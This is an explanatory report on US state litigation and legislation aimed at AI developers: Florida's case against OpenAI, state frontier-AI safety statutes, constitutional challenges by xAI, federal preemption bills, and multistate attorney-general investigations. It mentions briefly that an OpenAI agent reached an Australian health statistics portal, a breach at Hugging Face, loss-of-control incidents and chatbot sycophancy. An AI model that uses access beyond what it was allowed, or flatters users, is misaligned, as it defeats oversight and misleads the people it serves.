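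States don't always get these cases sent back to state court. Florida sued Snap, the company behind Snapchat, under a state law that restricts children's social media accounts, and in August 2025 a different federal judge refused to return the case to state court (Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025)). Florida appealed (Minsky (2025), *Fla. Urges 11th Circ. To Remand Snap Inc. Suit To State Court*).

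### Where Florida's case stands

On 28 September, Florida asked the court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply until the case ends. The injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state also wants limits on the chatbot's use of first-person language and on features that prolong conversations. Florida argues in its motion that OpenAI has publicly endorsed restraint and has "asked the government to tie them to the mast."

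Florida's request to control model development goes furthest beyond the state's own interests. The state cites the Hugging Face hack and an OpenAI agent's access to an Australian health statistics portal as evidence, but neither happened in Florida. A court with power over OpenAI can order it to change its conduct in San Francisco, but only as far as necessary to stop violations of Florida law, and it's hard to see how a consumer statute would justify supervising every new model. Altman's remarks about slowing down don't help Florida much, since a company can support rules for the whole industry and still oppose an order that binds only itself.

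An order about children in Florida is more realistic, but it would face constitutional objections too. In the Snap case, the judge refused a temporary injunction because he thought the state's restrictions on minors' accounts were probably unconstitutional. A complete ban on minors using ChatGPT would be broader in some ways, because students use it for schoolwork as well as conversation.

Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026), a running record of the case, lists the September motion as the latest step and the case as still under deliberation. OpenAI did not give up its right to contest personal jurisdiction in state court by removing the case to federal court, but it must raise the objection early or lose it.

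### What other states have won alone

A state can win a large judgment by itself, as New Mexico did against Meta. It kept its suit over harm to children on social media in its own courts, where a jury set penalties of $375 million. In August 2026 the state won another $567 million to abate a public nuisance, Tom's Hardware reported. New Mexico's statute allows up to $5,000 per violation, so the jury must have counted at least 75,000 violations. That makes the middle row of the penalty table look plausible for Florida.

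In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion without a trial, over claims that it had used facial recognition on Texans' photographs without consent. Texas had a biometric data statute with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Florida has no comparable chatbot statute to use in its case against OpenAI.

State suits against chatbot companies are newer. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and no state appears to have taken such a company to a verdict yet. That month, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle suits by several families, including the Florida mother's, which a judge in Orlando had allowed to proceed. Kentucky did not sign those settlements, so they don't prevent it from pursuing its own penalties.

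## Can one state's AI law bind developers everywhere, and can the federal government stop it?

Florida had to fit ChatGPT into a general consumer statute. Other states have written statutes specifically for AI, and some of these affect people outside the state that passed them. When California makes OpenAI publish a safety plan, people in Ohio can read it too, and it covers the same models they use.

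Four of these statutes can apply to a leading developer wherever it is incorporated or has its offices. The table shows the law as of December 2026.

| Statute | Who must comply | Main duty | Enforcer | Largest penalty | Start date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
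| New York, RAISE Act | Developers above the same two thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Texas, TRAIGA | Anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product Texans use, or develops or deploys AI there | Not to build or deploy AI for certain harmful purposes | Attorney general | $200,000 per violation, or $40,000 a day if it continues | 1 January 2026 |
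| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Companies doing business in Colorado that supply AI for important decisions about people | Give business customers documentation on the system's uses, data and limits | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation | 1 January 2027 |

Only the largest developers have trained models on the scale of 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all qualify or probably do, and none of them is chartered or headquartered in New York or Colorado.

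### What the statutes require

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's SB 53. Both laws require the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they test for catastrophic risk, and then to follow it. California defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Neither state sets a standard for how safe a model has to be. A developer breaks the law by ignoring its framework or lying about it, so a weak framework is mostly legal if the developer follows it.

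California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours. California counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that Governor Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September 2026 to recommend new rules, which should extend reporting to loss-of-control incidents of that kind. Mills also reports that California has enacted SB 813, under which the state will certify independent organizations to verify companies' safety claims.

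The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) covers more companies than any of the others but requires much less of them. It bans AI built or deployed with the intent to incite self-harm, violence or crime, to discriminate unlawfully, or to infringe constitutional rights. A developer whose chatbot encouraged a teenager to kill himself would break this law only if it had intended the chatbot to incite self-harm. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

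Colorado's law has changed the most. A 2024 act required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI decisions that unlawfully disfavor a group. Legislators replaced it before the state had enforced it, and the governor signed the new version on 14 May 2026 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The new version drops the duty of care and mostly requires paperwork about systems that influence decisions on jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and public services.

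For makers of general chatbots, the most important part of Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* is an exclusion. The act does not cover technology that answers questions in ordinary language if nobody markets or intends it for the decisions the act regulates, such as hiring or lending, and its usage policy forbids using its output to make them. OpenAI or xAI could therefore keep ChatGPT or Grok outside the act by adding a sentence to its usage policy and not selling the product for those decisions.

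A developer that does sell into those markets faces a larger penalty than the table suggests. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum at $20,000 per violation, and Colorado's consumer law counts each consumer or transaction as a separate violation, so fifty violations would equal California's $1 million. Until 2030, though, a company will usually get 60 days to correct a mistake, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

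Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, objects that final rules will arrive shortly before the law takes effect and asks for at least twelve months to comply. Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser's office has promised only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw is right that this promise isn't binding, and Weiser, who is term-limited, leaves office in January 2027, days after the law takes effect.

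### When a state's rule becomes the national rule

A developer trains a frontier model once, at great expense, and then serves it everywhere. It can't test for catastrophic risk to Californians alone, and if testing leads it to add a safeguard during training, every user gets it. The law professor Anu Bradford named the same pattern in European regulation the Brussels effect, in which a large market sets a strict rule and companies follow it worldwide because one product costs less than two.

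Whether a company will comply with an expensive state rule depends on the size of the state's market. If a developer earned $10 billion a year from American customers, spread in proportion to population, leaving California would cost it nearly $1.2 billion a year and leaving Colorado about $175 million. If both states adopted a rule that cost $300 million a year to follow, the developer would comply to keep its California customers. If only Colorado adopted it, withdrawing would be cheaper. The gap between the two states is wider for OpenAI, because Californians use ChatGPT more than their share of the population would suggest.

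Companies withhold a product from some users, or offer them a different version, when a state's rule depends on who is using the product or for what, and when they can separate those users cheaply. In 2018, Google launched an app feature that matched people's selfies to famous paintings but left out Illinois and Texas, which both restrict the collection of face data. In 2025, the social network Bluesky blocked users in Mississippi rather than check everyone's age as a new state law required. Colorado's new act is easy to handle the same way. A company could supply its documentation only to customers who make decisions about people in Colorado, or refuse to sell to them.

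Colorado's old law was harder to confine to one state. xAI said in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed that April, that it would have had to change Grok nationwide, and possibly retrain it, to meet the law's duty on algorithmic discrimination. That is plausible for a model trained once, but xAI was the plaintiff and had an interest in making the claim, and it gave no figure for the cost.

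"Follow the strictest state" is also becoming poor advice, because no single state is strictest on everything. A developer could meet both incident rules by reporting within New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 24-hour one for emergencies, but it would still file with two agencies that may ask different questions. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions and Colorado's act both take effect on 1 January 2027, with "vastly different thresholds" (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). According to Mills, Connecticut has also added an act that covers frontier models. Large developers can afford the lawyers for this, but complying in several states may burden a startup selling résumé-screening software more than SB 53 burdens OpenAI.

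### Can New York regulate training in Tennessee?

The main constitutional objection to these laws rests on the dormant commerce clause, and the leading decision is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork and import almost all of it, so nearly the whole cost fell on farmers elsewhere, but the Supreme Court upheld the ban.

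If New York enforced the RAISE Act in 2027 against xAI over a Grok model trained at the company's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, a judge would first ask whether the act favors New York companies over outsiders. It doesn't, because its thresholds are the same for every company. xAI could object that almost every company above those thresholds is based in another state, but that alone isn't discrimination. The pork producers in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* were in much the same position, and they didn't claim that California had discriminated against them.

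xAI's next argument would be that New York is controlling what happens in Tennessee. The pork producers made a broad version of it. They said that a state law is nearly always invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state, and all nine justices rejected that rule. A great many ordinary state laws change how companies behave elsewhere, the Court reasoned, and a farmer who disliked California's terms could sell his pork in other states.

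The Court left room for a narrower argument in a footnote, where it distinguished laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions "by those with no connection to the State". That argument wouldn't help xAI with a model it offers to New Yorkers, because their subscriptions are a connection. A developer with no New York customers would have a better argument but would hardly need it, since the RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating in New York.

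xAI would then turn to the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which even a neutral law fails if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. The pork producers lost on this point too, but the justices disagreed about why. Some thought that they had not shown a substantial burden. Others thought that judges have no way to weigh farmers' money against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. Four justices would have let the producers try to prove their case, and a fifth, Amy Coney Barrett, agreed that they had plausibly alleged a heavy burden.

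A developer with evidence of heavy costs therefore has some chance of defeating a state law, but little chance against the RAISE Act. Publishing a framework costs far less than training a model, and the leading developers had published similar documents before any state required it. New York's interest is also easier to defend than California's interest in how pigs are housed, because a catastrophe caused by a model trained in Tennessee could kill New Yorkers. xAI could reply that the benefit is speculative, but judges usually leave that question to legislators when public safety is at stake.

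Harsher laws would be more vulnerable:

- If New York banned anyone from training a large model without its permission, it would be regulating work in Tennessee whether or not the model ever reached a New Yorker. That looks like the direct regulation the footnote describes, and it would impose a much heavier burden.
- If two states set requirements that no single model could meet, the developer could cite *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959). Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards while Arkansas required straight ones, and the Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule. No two of the four AI statutes conflict in this way.
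- SB 53 has a weak spot of its own. Large developers must regularly send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, even unreleased ones, and the statute doesn't limit this to use in California. OpenAI and Anthropic can hardly object, since they work there. A Texas company that tested an unreleased model only in Texas could. A judge might avoid the constitutional question by presuming, as California courts do, that the legislature meant to regulate only inside the state.

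*Dormancy and Delaware* reads the pork decision as authorizing "extensive forms of extraterritorial regulation". That is a fair description of rules triggered by a sale inside the state. Whether it also covers rules triggered by training is unsettled, because no court has yet decided a dormant commerce clause challenge to a frontier AI statute.

xAI's complaint against Colorado came closest to raising it. The company argued that the old act protected Colorado residents wherever they were. It gave the example of a Coloradan who visits a clinic in another state, run by a company with no office in Colorado, that uses Grok to help make a medical decision. On xAI's reading, that one decision could expose it to liability in Colorado. It cited *Styczinski v. Arnold* (2022), in which a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law that covered precious-metal sales to Minnesotans anywhere in the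 world.

This was a better argument than the pork producers had, because it concerned transactions outside the state and not just effects there. But *Styczinski* came before the pork decision, and the clinic's visitor was an unusual case that a judge could have excluded without striking down the act. Colorado's replacement act largely removes the problem, because it covers a decision only if the business making it operates in Colorado, and a developer owes documentation only if it supplied the system for such decisions.

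### Where companies have sued

xAI has brought the two main court challenges by a developer to a state AI law, one in California and one in Colorado, both in federal court.

California's AB 2013 has required developers since 1 January 2026 to post a summary of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists twelve topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal information, and when the developer collected them. The law applies to developers of any size. It sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law.

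xAI sued in the federal court for central California on 29 December 2025, three days before the duty began. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* lists its claims as compelled speech, an uncompensated taking of trade secrets, and vagueness. Interstate commerce is not among them, and it would have been an awkward argument for a company that gave its own principal place of business as Palo Alto. In xAI's motion for an injunction, the company asked the judge to stop California from enforcing the law while the case went on.

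Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. On the evidence so far, he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which states may regulate more freely than other speech, and that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. He decided only that the law could operate for the time being, so AI Law Wiki overstates the decision a little when it calls it the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law.

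The company's best precedent is a September 2024 Ninth Circuit ruling for X Corp., Musk's social network, against another California law. That law, AB 587, required social media companies to report on how they moderate content. The court thought some of the reporting rules probably violated the First Amendment, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which had filed a brief on X's side. But AB 587 made X explain how it defined contested subjects such as hate speech, whereas the size of a dataset and the date of its collection are plain facts.

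California argues that the summaries help people compare AI systems, and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to reveal. xAI answers that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals what to collect. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the brief the institute filed in July in support of the law. In it, the institute argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about AI. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reports that the court had not ruled by 28 November. Developers must comply in the meantime, and both OpenAI and xAI have posted summaries that name only broad groups of data.

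Judge Forrest's question also matters for SB 53. If the state may compel only short, factual statements about a product, a developer could challenge the duty to publish a safety framework, which requires judgments about future risk. No developer appears to have sued over SB 53. Anthropic supported the bill, and other developers may see little to gain from challenging a law whose requirements they already mostly meet.

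In Colorado, xAI sued on 9 April 2026, about twelve weeks before the old act was due to take effect. The U.S. Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. The state offered little resistance, perhaps because its own officials had criticized the law for two years. xAI's complaint quotes Weiser, the defendant, calling it "really problematic". All three parties asked the court to suspend the case while legislators reconsidered the law. On 27 April a magistrate judge shielded violations from penalties until two weeks after any ruling on an injunction, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. The legislature passed the replacement two weeks after the judge's order.

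xAI got most of what it wanted without a ruling, because Colorado's legislature replaced the AI law that the company was challenging. The lawsuit may have sped up the legislature, but Colorado had already delayed the law once, and its governor had wanted to change it since the day he signed it. The case was still listed as open on 1 June (Gibson 2026, *xAI v. Weiser*), but the court probably has little left to decide, since courts don't normally rule on a law that has been replaced.

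These suits also show that a company has less choice of court than a state does. A developer that wants to block a state law has to sue the official who enforces it, usually in that state. xAI could choose federal court over state court and, in California, one federal district over another, but an appeal from either district would have gone to the Ninth Circuit. A developer based in Texas might be able to sue there instead. In *Defense Distributed v. Grewal* (2020), the federal appeals court for Texas let a Texas company sue New Jersey's attorney general in Texas because he had sent it a letter demanding that it stop publishing files for 3D-printed guns. If New York or California sent a similar demand to SpaceX at its Texas headquarters, SpaceX could try the same. Its argument for suing in Texas would be much weaker if the letter enforced only the sending state's own rules within that state.

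### What the president can do without Congress

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation, which it described as creating "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". The order could not cancel any state law because it only instructed the president's own officials. Under the Constitution, federal law can override state law, which is called preemption, but this takes an act of Congress or a rule that Congress has authorized an agency to make.

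The order therefore relied on pressure. It told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with burdensome AI laws, and asked two federal agencies to consider rules or policies that might override state ones. Colorado's law was the only state law it criticized by name.

The Justice Department's first move was to join xAI's suit, which appears to be the only case it has brought or joined against a state AI statute. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* describes the department's claim as one of equal protection. The old act banned discrimination but allowed companies to use AI to increase diversity, which the department said authorized discrimination by race and sex. The department also had a practical reason to choose that claim,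 because a federal statute lets the U.S. attorney general join private equal protection suits. The task force has therefore not yet tested the order's main complaint, that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are fairly safe from the task force for now, because neither mentions discrimination and the pork decision makes the commerce argument difficult. In July 2026 the administration made another proposal, aimed at state AI laws that it accuses of imposing an ideology. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the proposal singled out Colorado's act, which the legislature had by then voted to replace.

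The order hasn't deterred states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after it was issued. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were "increasingly" doing what the president had warned them against.

Existing federal statutes override some state rules on AI. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what their users post. In August 2025, a federal judge in Sacramento relied on it to strike down a California law that required large platforms to remove deceptive election deepfakes. Section 230 is less likely to protect a chatbot's developer, because the company's own model generates the answers.

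### The bills before Congress

Only Congress could override all the state AI statutes at once, and so far it has declined. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Since then, supporters of preemption have mostly offered federal safety rules in exchange for it.

| Federal measure | Effect on state law | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
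| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly; calls for lawsuits and funding pressure | In force; the Justice Department has joined one case |
| White House legislative framework, March 2026 | Asks Congress to replace the patchwork with one national policy | A recommendation only |
| Great American AI Act, House draft, June 2026 | Three-year bar on state laws "targeting the development of AI models" | Not enacted |
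| Senate draft, September 2026 | Would override state AI laws | Not enacted |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the House draft on 4 June. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. SB 53 has no requirement as demanding as these audits.

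House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If the phrase on model development accurately describes the draft's scope, Tech Times' headline about consumer protections is too broad. The draft would probably suspend SB 53, the RAISE Act and AB 2013, which all regulate how companies build or test models. Colorado could still regulate at least the employers and lenders that use AI.

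The Senate draft goes further in both directions. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A federal agency with that power could stop a release that the developer considers safe, which no state can do now. The risk for people who rely on state law is that Congress might pass the override and then weaken or underfund the agency. Under the House draft, the states would at least get their powers back after three years.

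Any bill this Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 dies, and its sponsors have to start again. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counts dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. Few have attracted serious support from both parties.

### Which state powers would survive

A federal AI law would probably leave corporate law alone. Congress normally lets state law govern corporations and adds specific federal duties. In *Cort v. Ash* (1975), the Supreme Court refused to let a shareholder sue directors under a federal campaign finance law, partly because relations between a company and its shareholders are traditionally a matter for the states. Delaware would still decide what directors owe the company. Its courts might hear more cases, since shareholders could sue directors who knowingly let the company break the new federal law.

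Charity supervision is nearly as safe from federal preemption. California's and Delaware's charity laws predate AI chatbots by decades and apply to hospitals and museums in the same way as to the OpenAI Foundation, so they don't target AI development. To displace them, Congress would also have to say who should protect the Foundation's assets instead, and neither draft appears to do so.

OpenAI's 2025 promises to the two states are a harder case, because some of them concern the development and release of models. The company could argue that a federal law had displaced them, and California would answer that it is enforcing a contract. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the Supreme Court let passengers sue over frequent-flyer terms, even though a federal statute barred states from regulating airlines' services, because the airline had made those promises itself. But in *American Trucking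 Associations v. City of Los Angeles* (2013), the Court treated contract terms as regulation when the city's port backed them with criminal penalties. OpenAI could argue that its promises also amounted to regulation, because it made them to officials who were threatening to sue. The nonprofit's power to appoint directors would almost certainly survive. The rule that directors must put safety first probably would too, since it is in the PBC's own charter.

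The December order told the president's advisers not to propose overriding state child safety laws. Whether general consumer law would survive depends most on the wording Congress chooses. A ban on state laws "targeting" AI development would not obviously cover a statute against deceptive advertising, but a ban on laws "relating to" AI might. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a federal statute barring states from enforcing any law "relating to" airline rates prevented attorneys general from using their ordinary consumer laws against misleading airfare advertisements.

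Even under the narrower wording, a company could object to the remedy a state seeks rather than the law it relies on. Bonta's suit over the Hugging Face hack rests on general statutes, but he wants a court to change how OpenAI works. If the House draft became law, OpenAI would surely argue that such an order targets the development of AI models. California could more easily defend a fine for past conduct.

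## How do attorneys general work together, and how well does it work?

In a multistate investigation, several attorneys general question one company together, usually hoping to reach one settlement. No federal law organizes the arrangement. Each office acts under its own state's statutes and can leave at any time, so the 42 states investigating OpenAI are legally running 42 separate inquiries and sharing their work.

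Attorneys general can share evidence because state consumer laws are so alike. The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* points out that these laws don't require an attorney general to prove that any particular consumer was harmed. Evidence that a company misled the public in Ohio will usually also help a case in Oregon.

### From the first call to the settlement

A case usually starts when one or two offices notice a problem and ask others to join, often through the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). The offices that do most of the work become the *lead states*, and an executive committee of several more helps them write the questions, read the documents and negotiate. The other offices get updates, comment on drafts and decide at the end whether to sign.

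*42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York served the subpoena for the whole coalition. New York's power to demand records comes from New York law, so the other 41 offices need either their own subpoenas or the company's consent for New York to share the records it receives. Companies usually consent, because answering dozens of subpoenas with different deadlines would be worse.

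A confidentiality agreement sets the terms for sharing documents. It matters because each state has its own public records law, so a journalist might be able to get a document from one state that another would keep secret. The states also sign an agreement among themselves so they can exchange legal advice without losing the right to withhold it from the company.

The company often also signs a *tolling agreement*, which pauses the states' deadline to sue. In return, the company gets a chance to negotiate before anyone files a complaint.

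Each office pays its own staff, so the lead states bear most of the cost. Members may split expert witness fees or apply for a grant from NAAG, which manages funds from earlier settlements. The states normally recover these costs from the settlement and divide the rest by a formula based largely on population, with a minimum for the smallest states.

The company pays money and makes promises, and in return it gets a *release*, in which each state that signs gives up its claims over the conduct in question. The release is worth more to the company when more states sign. Law360 reports that 55 attorneys general signed the $7.4 billion opioid settlement with Purdue Pharma and the Sackler family in June 2025. A chatbot developer would probably want a release covering every model it had ever offered, but the states would do better to limit it to the harms they had investigated.

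### Does joining pay?

A state can stay out of a multistate settlement and negotiate alone. Google's settlements over location tracking allow an unusually good comparison of the two approaches, because several states pursued similar claims separately.

In 2018 the Associated Press reported that Google kept recording people's locations after they turned off a setting called Location History. Oregon, which had a Democratic attorney general, and Nebraska, which had a Republican one, led 40 states to a $391.5 million settlement in November 2022. Five states and the District of Columbia settled separately. The table shows each settlement amount per resident.

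| Who settled with Google | Year | Amount | Per resident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 states together | 2022 | $391.5 million | $1.70 |
| Arizona | 2022 | $85 million | $11.50 |
| Indiana | 2022 | $20 million | $2.90 |
| District of Columbia | 2022 | $9.5 million | $14 |
| Washington | 2023 | $39.9 million | $5.10 |
| California | 2023 | $93 million | $2.40 |
| Texas (location and other claims) | 2025 | $1.375 billion | $44 |

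Every jurisdiction that stayed out got more per resident than the 40 states did. Texas's figure is the least comparable, because its deal also settled claims that Google had tracked people in private browsing mode and collected scans of their faces and voices. The scans fell under the biometric statute that Texas had already used against Meta.

Even without Texas, the comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of acting alone, because states with strong evidence or large offices are the most likely to do so. Arizona, for example, litigated against Google for more than two years before settling. Most of the 40 states would never have sued alone, so without the joint settlement they would have received nothing instead of $1.70.

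The Meta settlement of August 2026 is a harder test because it involved much more money and one state had already won at trial. A coalition of states sued Meta in federal court in 2023, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children and had misled the public about the risks. Trial began on 18 August 2026 with the claims of California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. Those four states sought roughly $200 billion in penalties, according to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026).

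Meta settled eight days later with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Texas made a parallel deal, which brings the total to 52 jurisdictions. Florida and New Mexico are the only states that joined neither deal. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had also presided over Musk's suit against OpenAI, approved the settlement the same day, as The Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas* reports. Meta denied liability.

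The headline figure of $18 billion includes $12.1 billion that Meta guaranteed the coalition over ten years and Texas's separate payment, which The Texas Tribune (2026) puts at over $1 billion. The other $5 billion or so depends on what Google and TikTok do.

California expects $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion, or about $38 to $53 per resident. Minnesota expects $214 million to $307 million, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children*, 2026), which is almost the same per resident. If Texas's total is close to $1 billion, it got a little over $30 per resident, so negotiating separately doesn't seem to have earned it more.

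New Mexico did far better than the coalition, at least on paper. Its jury penalties and nuisance award total $942 million, about $440 per resident. At that rate, the coalition's 51 members would have collected more than $120 billion. In *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026), New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said his state had also won protections the joint deal lacks, including a direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot conversations with minors. He still called the joint settlement historic.

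A judgment is less certain than a settlement, because a higher court can reduce or overturn it. A small state can also be vulnerable to a company's threat to leave. In April, Meta threatened to withdraw its apps from New Mexico rather than obey the court order that Torrez wanted. The state has about two million people, so Meta could afford to leave, but it could not credibly have threatened to leave 47 states.

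Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, turned the deal down (Frigerio, 2026, *Florida rejects Meta's $18B settlement in federal social media safety lawsuit*). He called it weak and said the state would not accept "pennies on the dollar", according to Law360's *AG Says Florida Won't Take Part In Meta's 'Weak' $17B Deal*. The phrase is arithmetically accurate, since the guaranteed $12.1 billion is about 6 percent of what just four states were seeking, but maximum penalties are a poor guide to what a court will award. At California's rate, Florida gave up roughly $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion for the chance of winning more.

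The solo case and the joint one probably helped each other. Because New Mexico did not wait for the coalition, its jury returned a verdict in March, five months before the federal trial. The verdict showed Meta that jurors would count tens of thousands of violations, so the company had reason to fear a jury when it settled with the other states.

### The record on AI

Attorneys general have signed many joint letters to AI developers but have so far reached no joint settlement with one over its models. Leaving aside California and Delaware's review of OpenAI's recapitalization, these are the main joint actions:

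| Date | Action | Who joined | What they wanted | Result by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Letter to about a dozen AI companies | 44 attorneys general, led by two Democrats and two Republicans | An end to sexualized chats with children and other harm to them | No binding commitments |
| November 2025 | AI task force | North Carolina (Democrat) and Utah (Republican), with OpenAI and Microsoft | Basic safeguards that developers would adopt voluntarily | No enforcement power |
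| December 2025 | Letter to 13 AI companies | 42 attorneys general, led by two Democrats and two Republicans | Outside audits, tests before release and recall procedures | No binding commitments |
| May 2026 | Letter to the SEC | Montana (Republican) and nine others | Close review of OpenAI's share offering | No public result |
| June 2026 | Investigation of OpenAI | 42 attorneys general from both parties | Company records | Still open |
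| August 2026 | Letter to OpenAI on the Hugging Face hack | 15 attorneys general, all Republicans | Answers about its safety controls | Alabama also sent its own subpoena |

The first letter followed a Reuters report that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic" conversations with children. The attorneys general warned that they would hold companies responsible for knowingly harming children. Yet the joint settlement with Meta a year later did not include the direct ban on such conversations that New Mexico had won. However, the coalition's 2023 complaint was about the design of Instagram and Facebook, and Meta would have wanted something in return for promises about a different product.

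In the December letter, the attorneys general asked for more specific measures. They were worried about *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and about answers that feed a user's delusions. They wanted companies to let independent auditors test for both and publish the findings without company approval. The letter cannot compel companies to do this, but it makes it harder for them to argue later that they didn't know about the danger, which matters in states where penalties depend on what a defendant knew.

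Attorneys general Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Derek Brown of Utah set up the task force with the Attorney General Alliance, a nonprofit that accepts corporate sponsors. There is a reasonable case for including developers, who know things about their models that no state employee does. But seven months later, 42 states were investigating OpenAI, one of the task force's two founding companies. If OpenAI had helped write any of the task force's safeguards, it would have been awkward for the states to judge the company by them.

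Several states have a more independent arrangement for data privacy. In 2025, regulators from seven states, including California, Colorado and Indiana, formed a consortium to share expertise and coordinate enforcement of their privacy laws. No such group exists for AI safety.

The June investigation is the first joint action that OpenAI is legally required to answer. The subpoena also covers sycophancy, health data and the treatment of older users, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). The coalition must be bipartisan, since neither party holds close to 42 attorney general offices. OpenAI says it already has measures in place to protect users (Associated Press, in PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026).

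The subpoena and the December letter both cover sycophancy. Moving from a warning to a formal demand is common, and it took the states six months. But the subpoena is broad, and a request for records on nearly everything a company does can produce millions of pages that nobody has time to read.

The SEC letter was different because the attorneys general wrote partly as investors. On 12 May 2026, Montana's Austin Knudsen and nine colleagues asked the commission to scrutinize OpenAI's filings for conflicts between Sam Altman's personal investments and the company's contracts, as Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) reports. They argued that state pension funds would become "forced buyers" once index funds had to own the stock. They wrote to the SEC because states have been unable to review offerings of exchange-listed shares since 1996, although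 they can still prosecute securities fraud.

The request was modest, since SEC staff routinely review a company's first registration statement. Its main value may be that, if OpenAI left a material conflict out of its prospectus, ten states could show they had raised the subject in advance.

### What gets in the way

Attorneys general cooperate across party lines more readily in cases against companies than in cases against the federal government. Paul Nolette, a political scientist at Marquette University, counted about 160 multistate suits against the first Trump administration, twice as many as in Barack Obama's eight years, and Democrats brought nearly all of them. Attorneys general from both parties still join suits over children, privacy and fraud.

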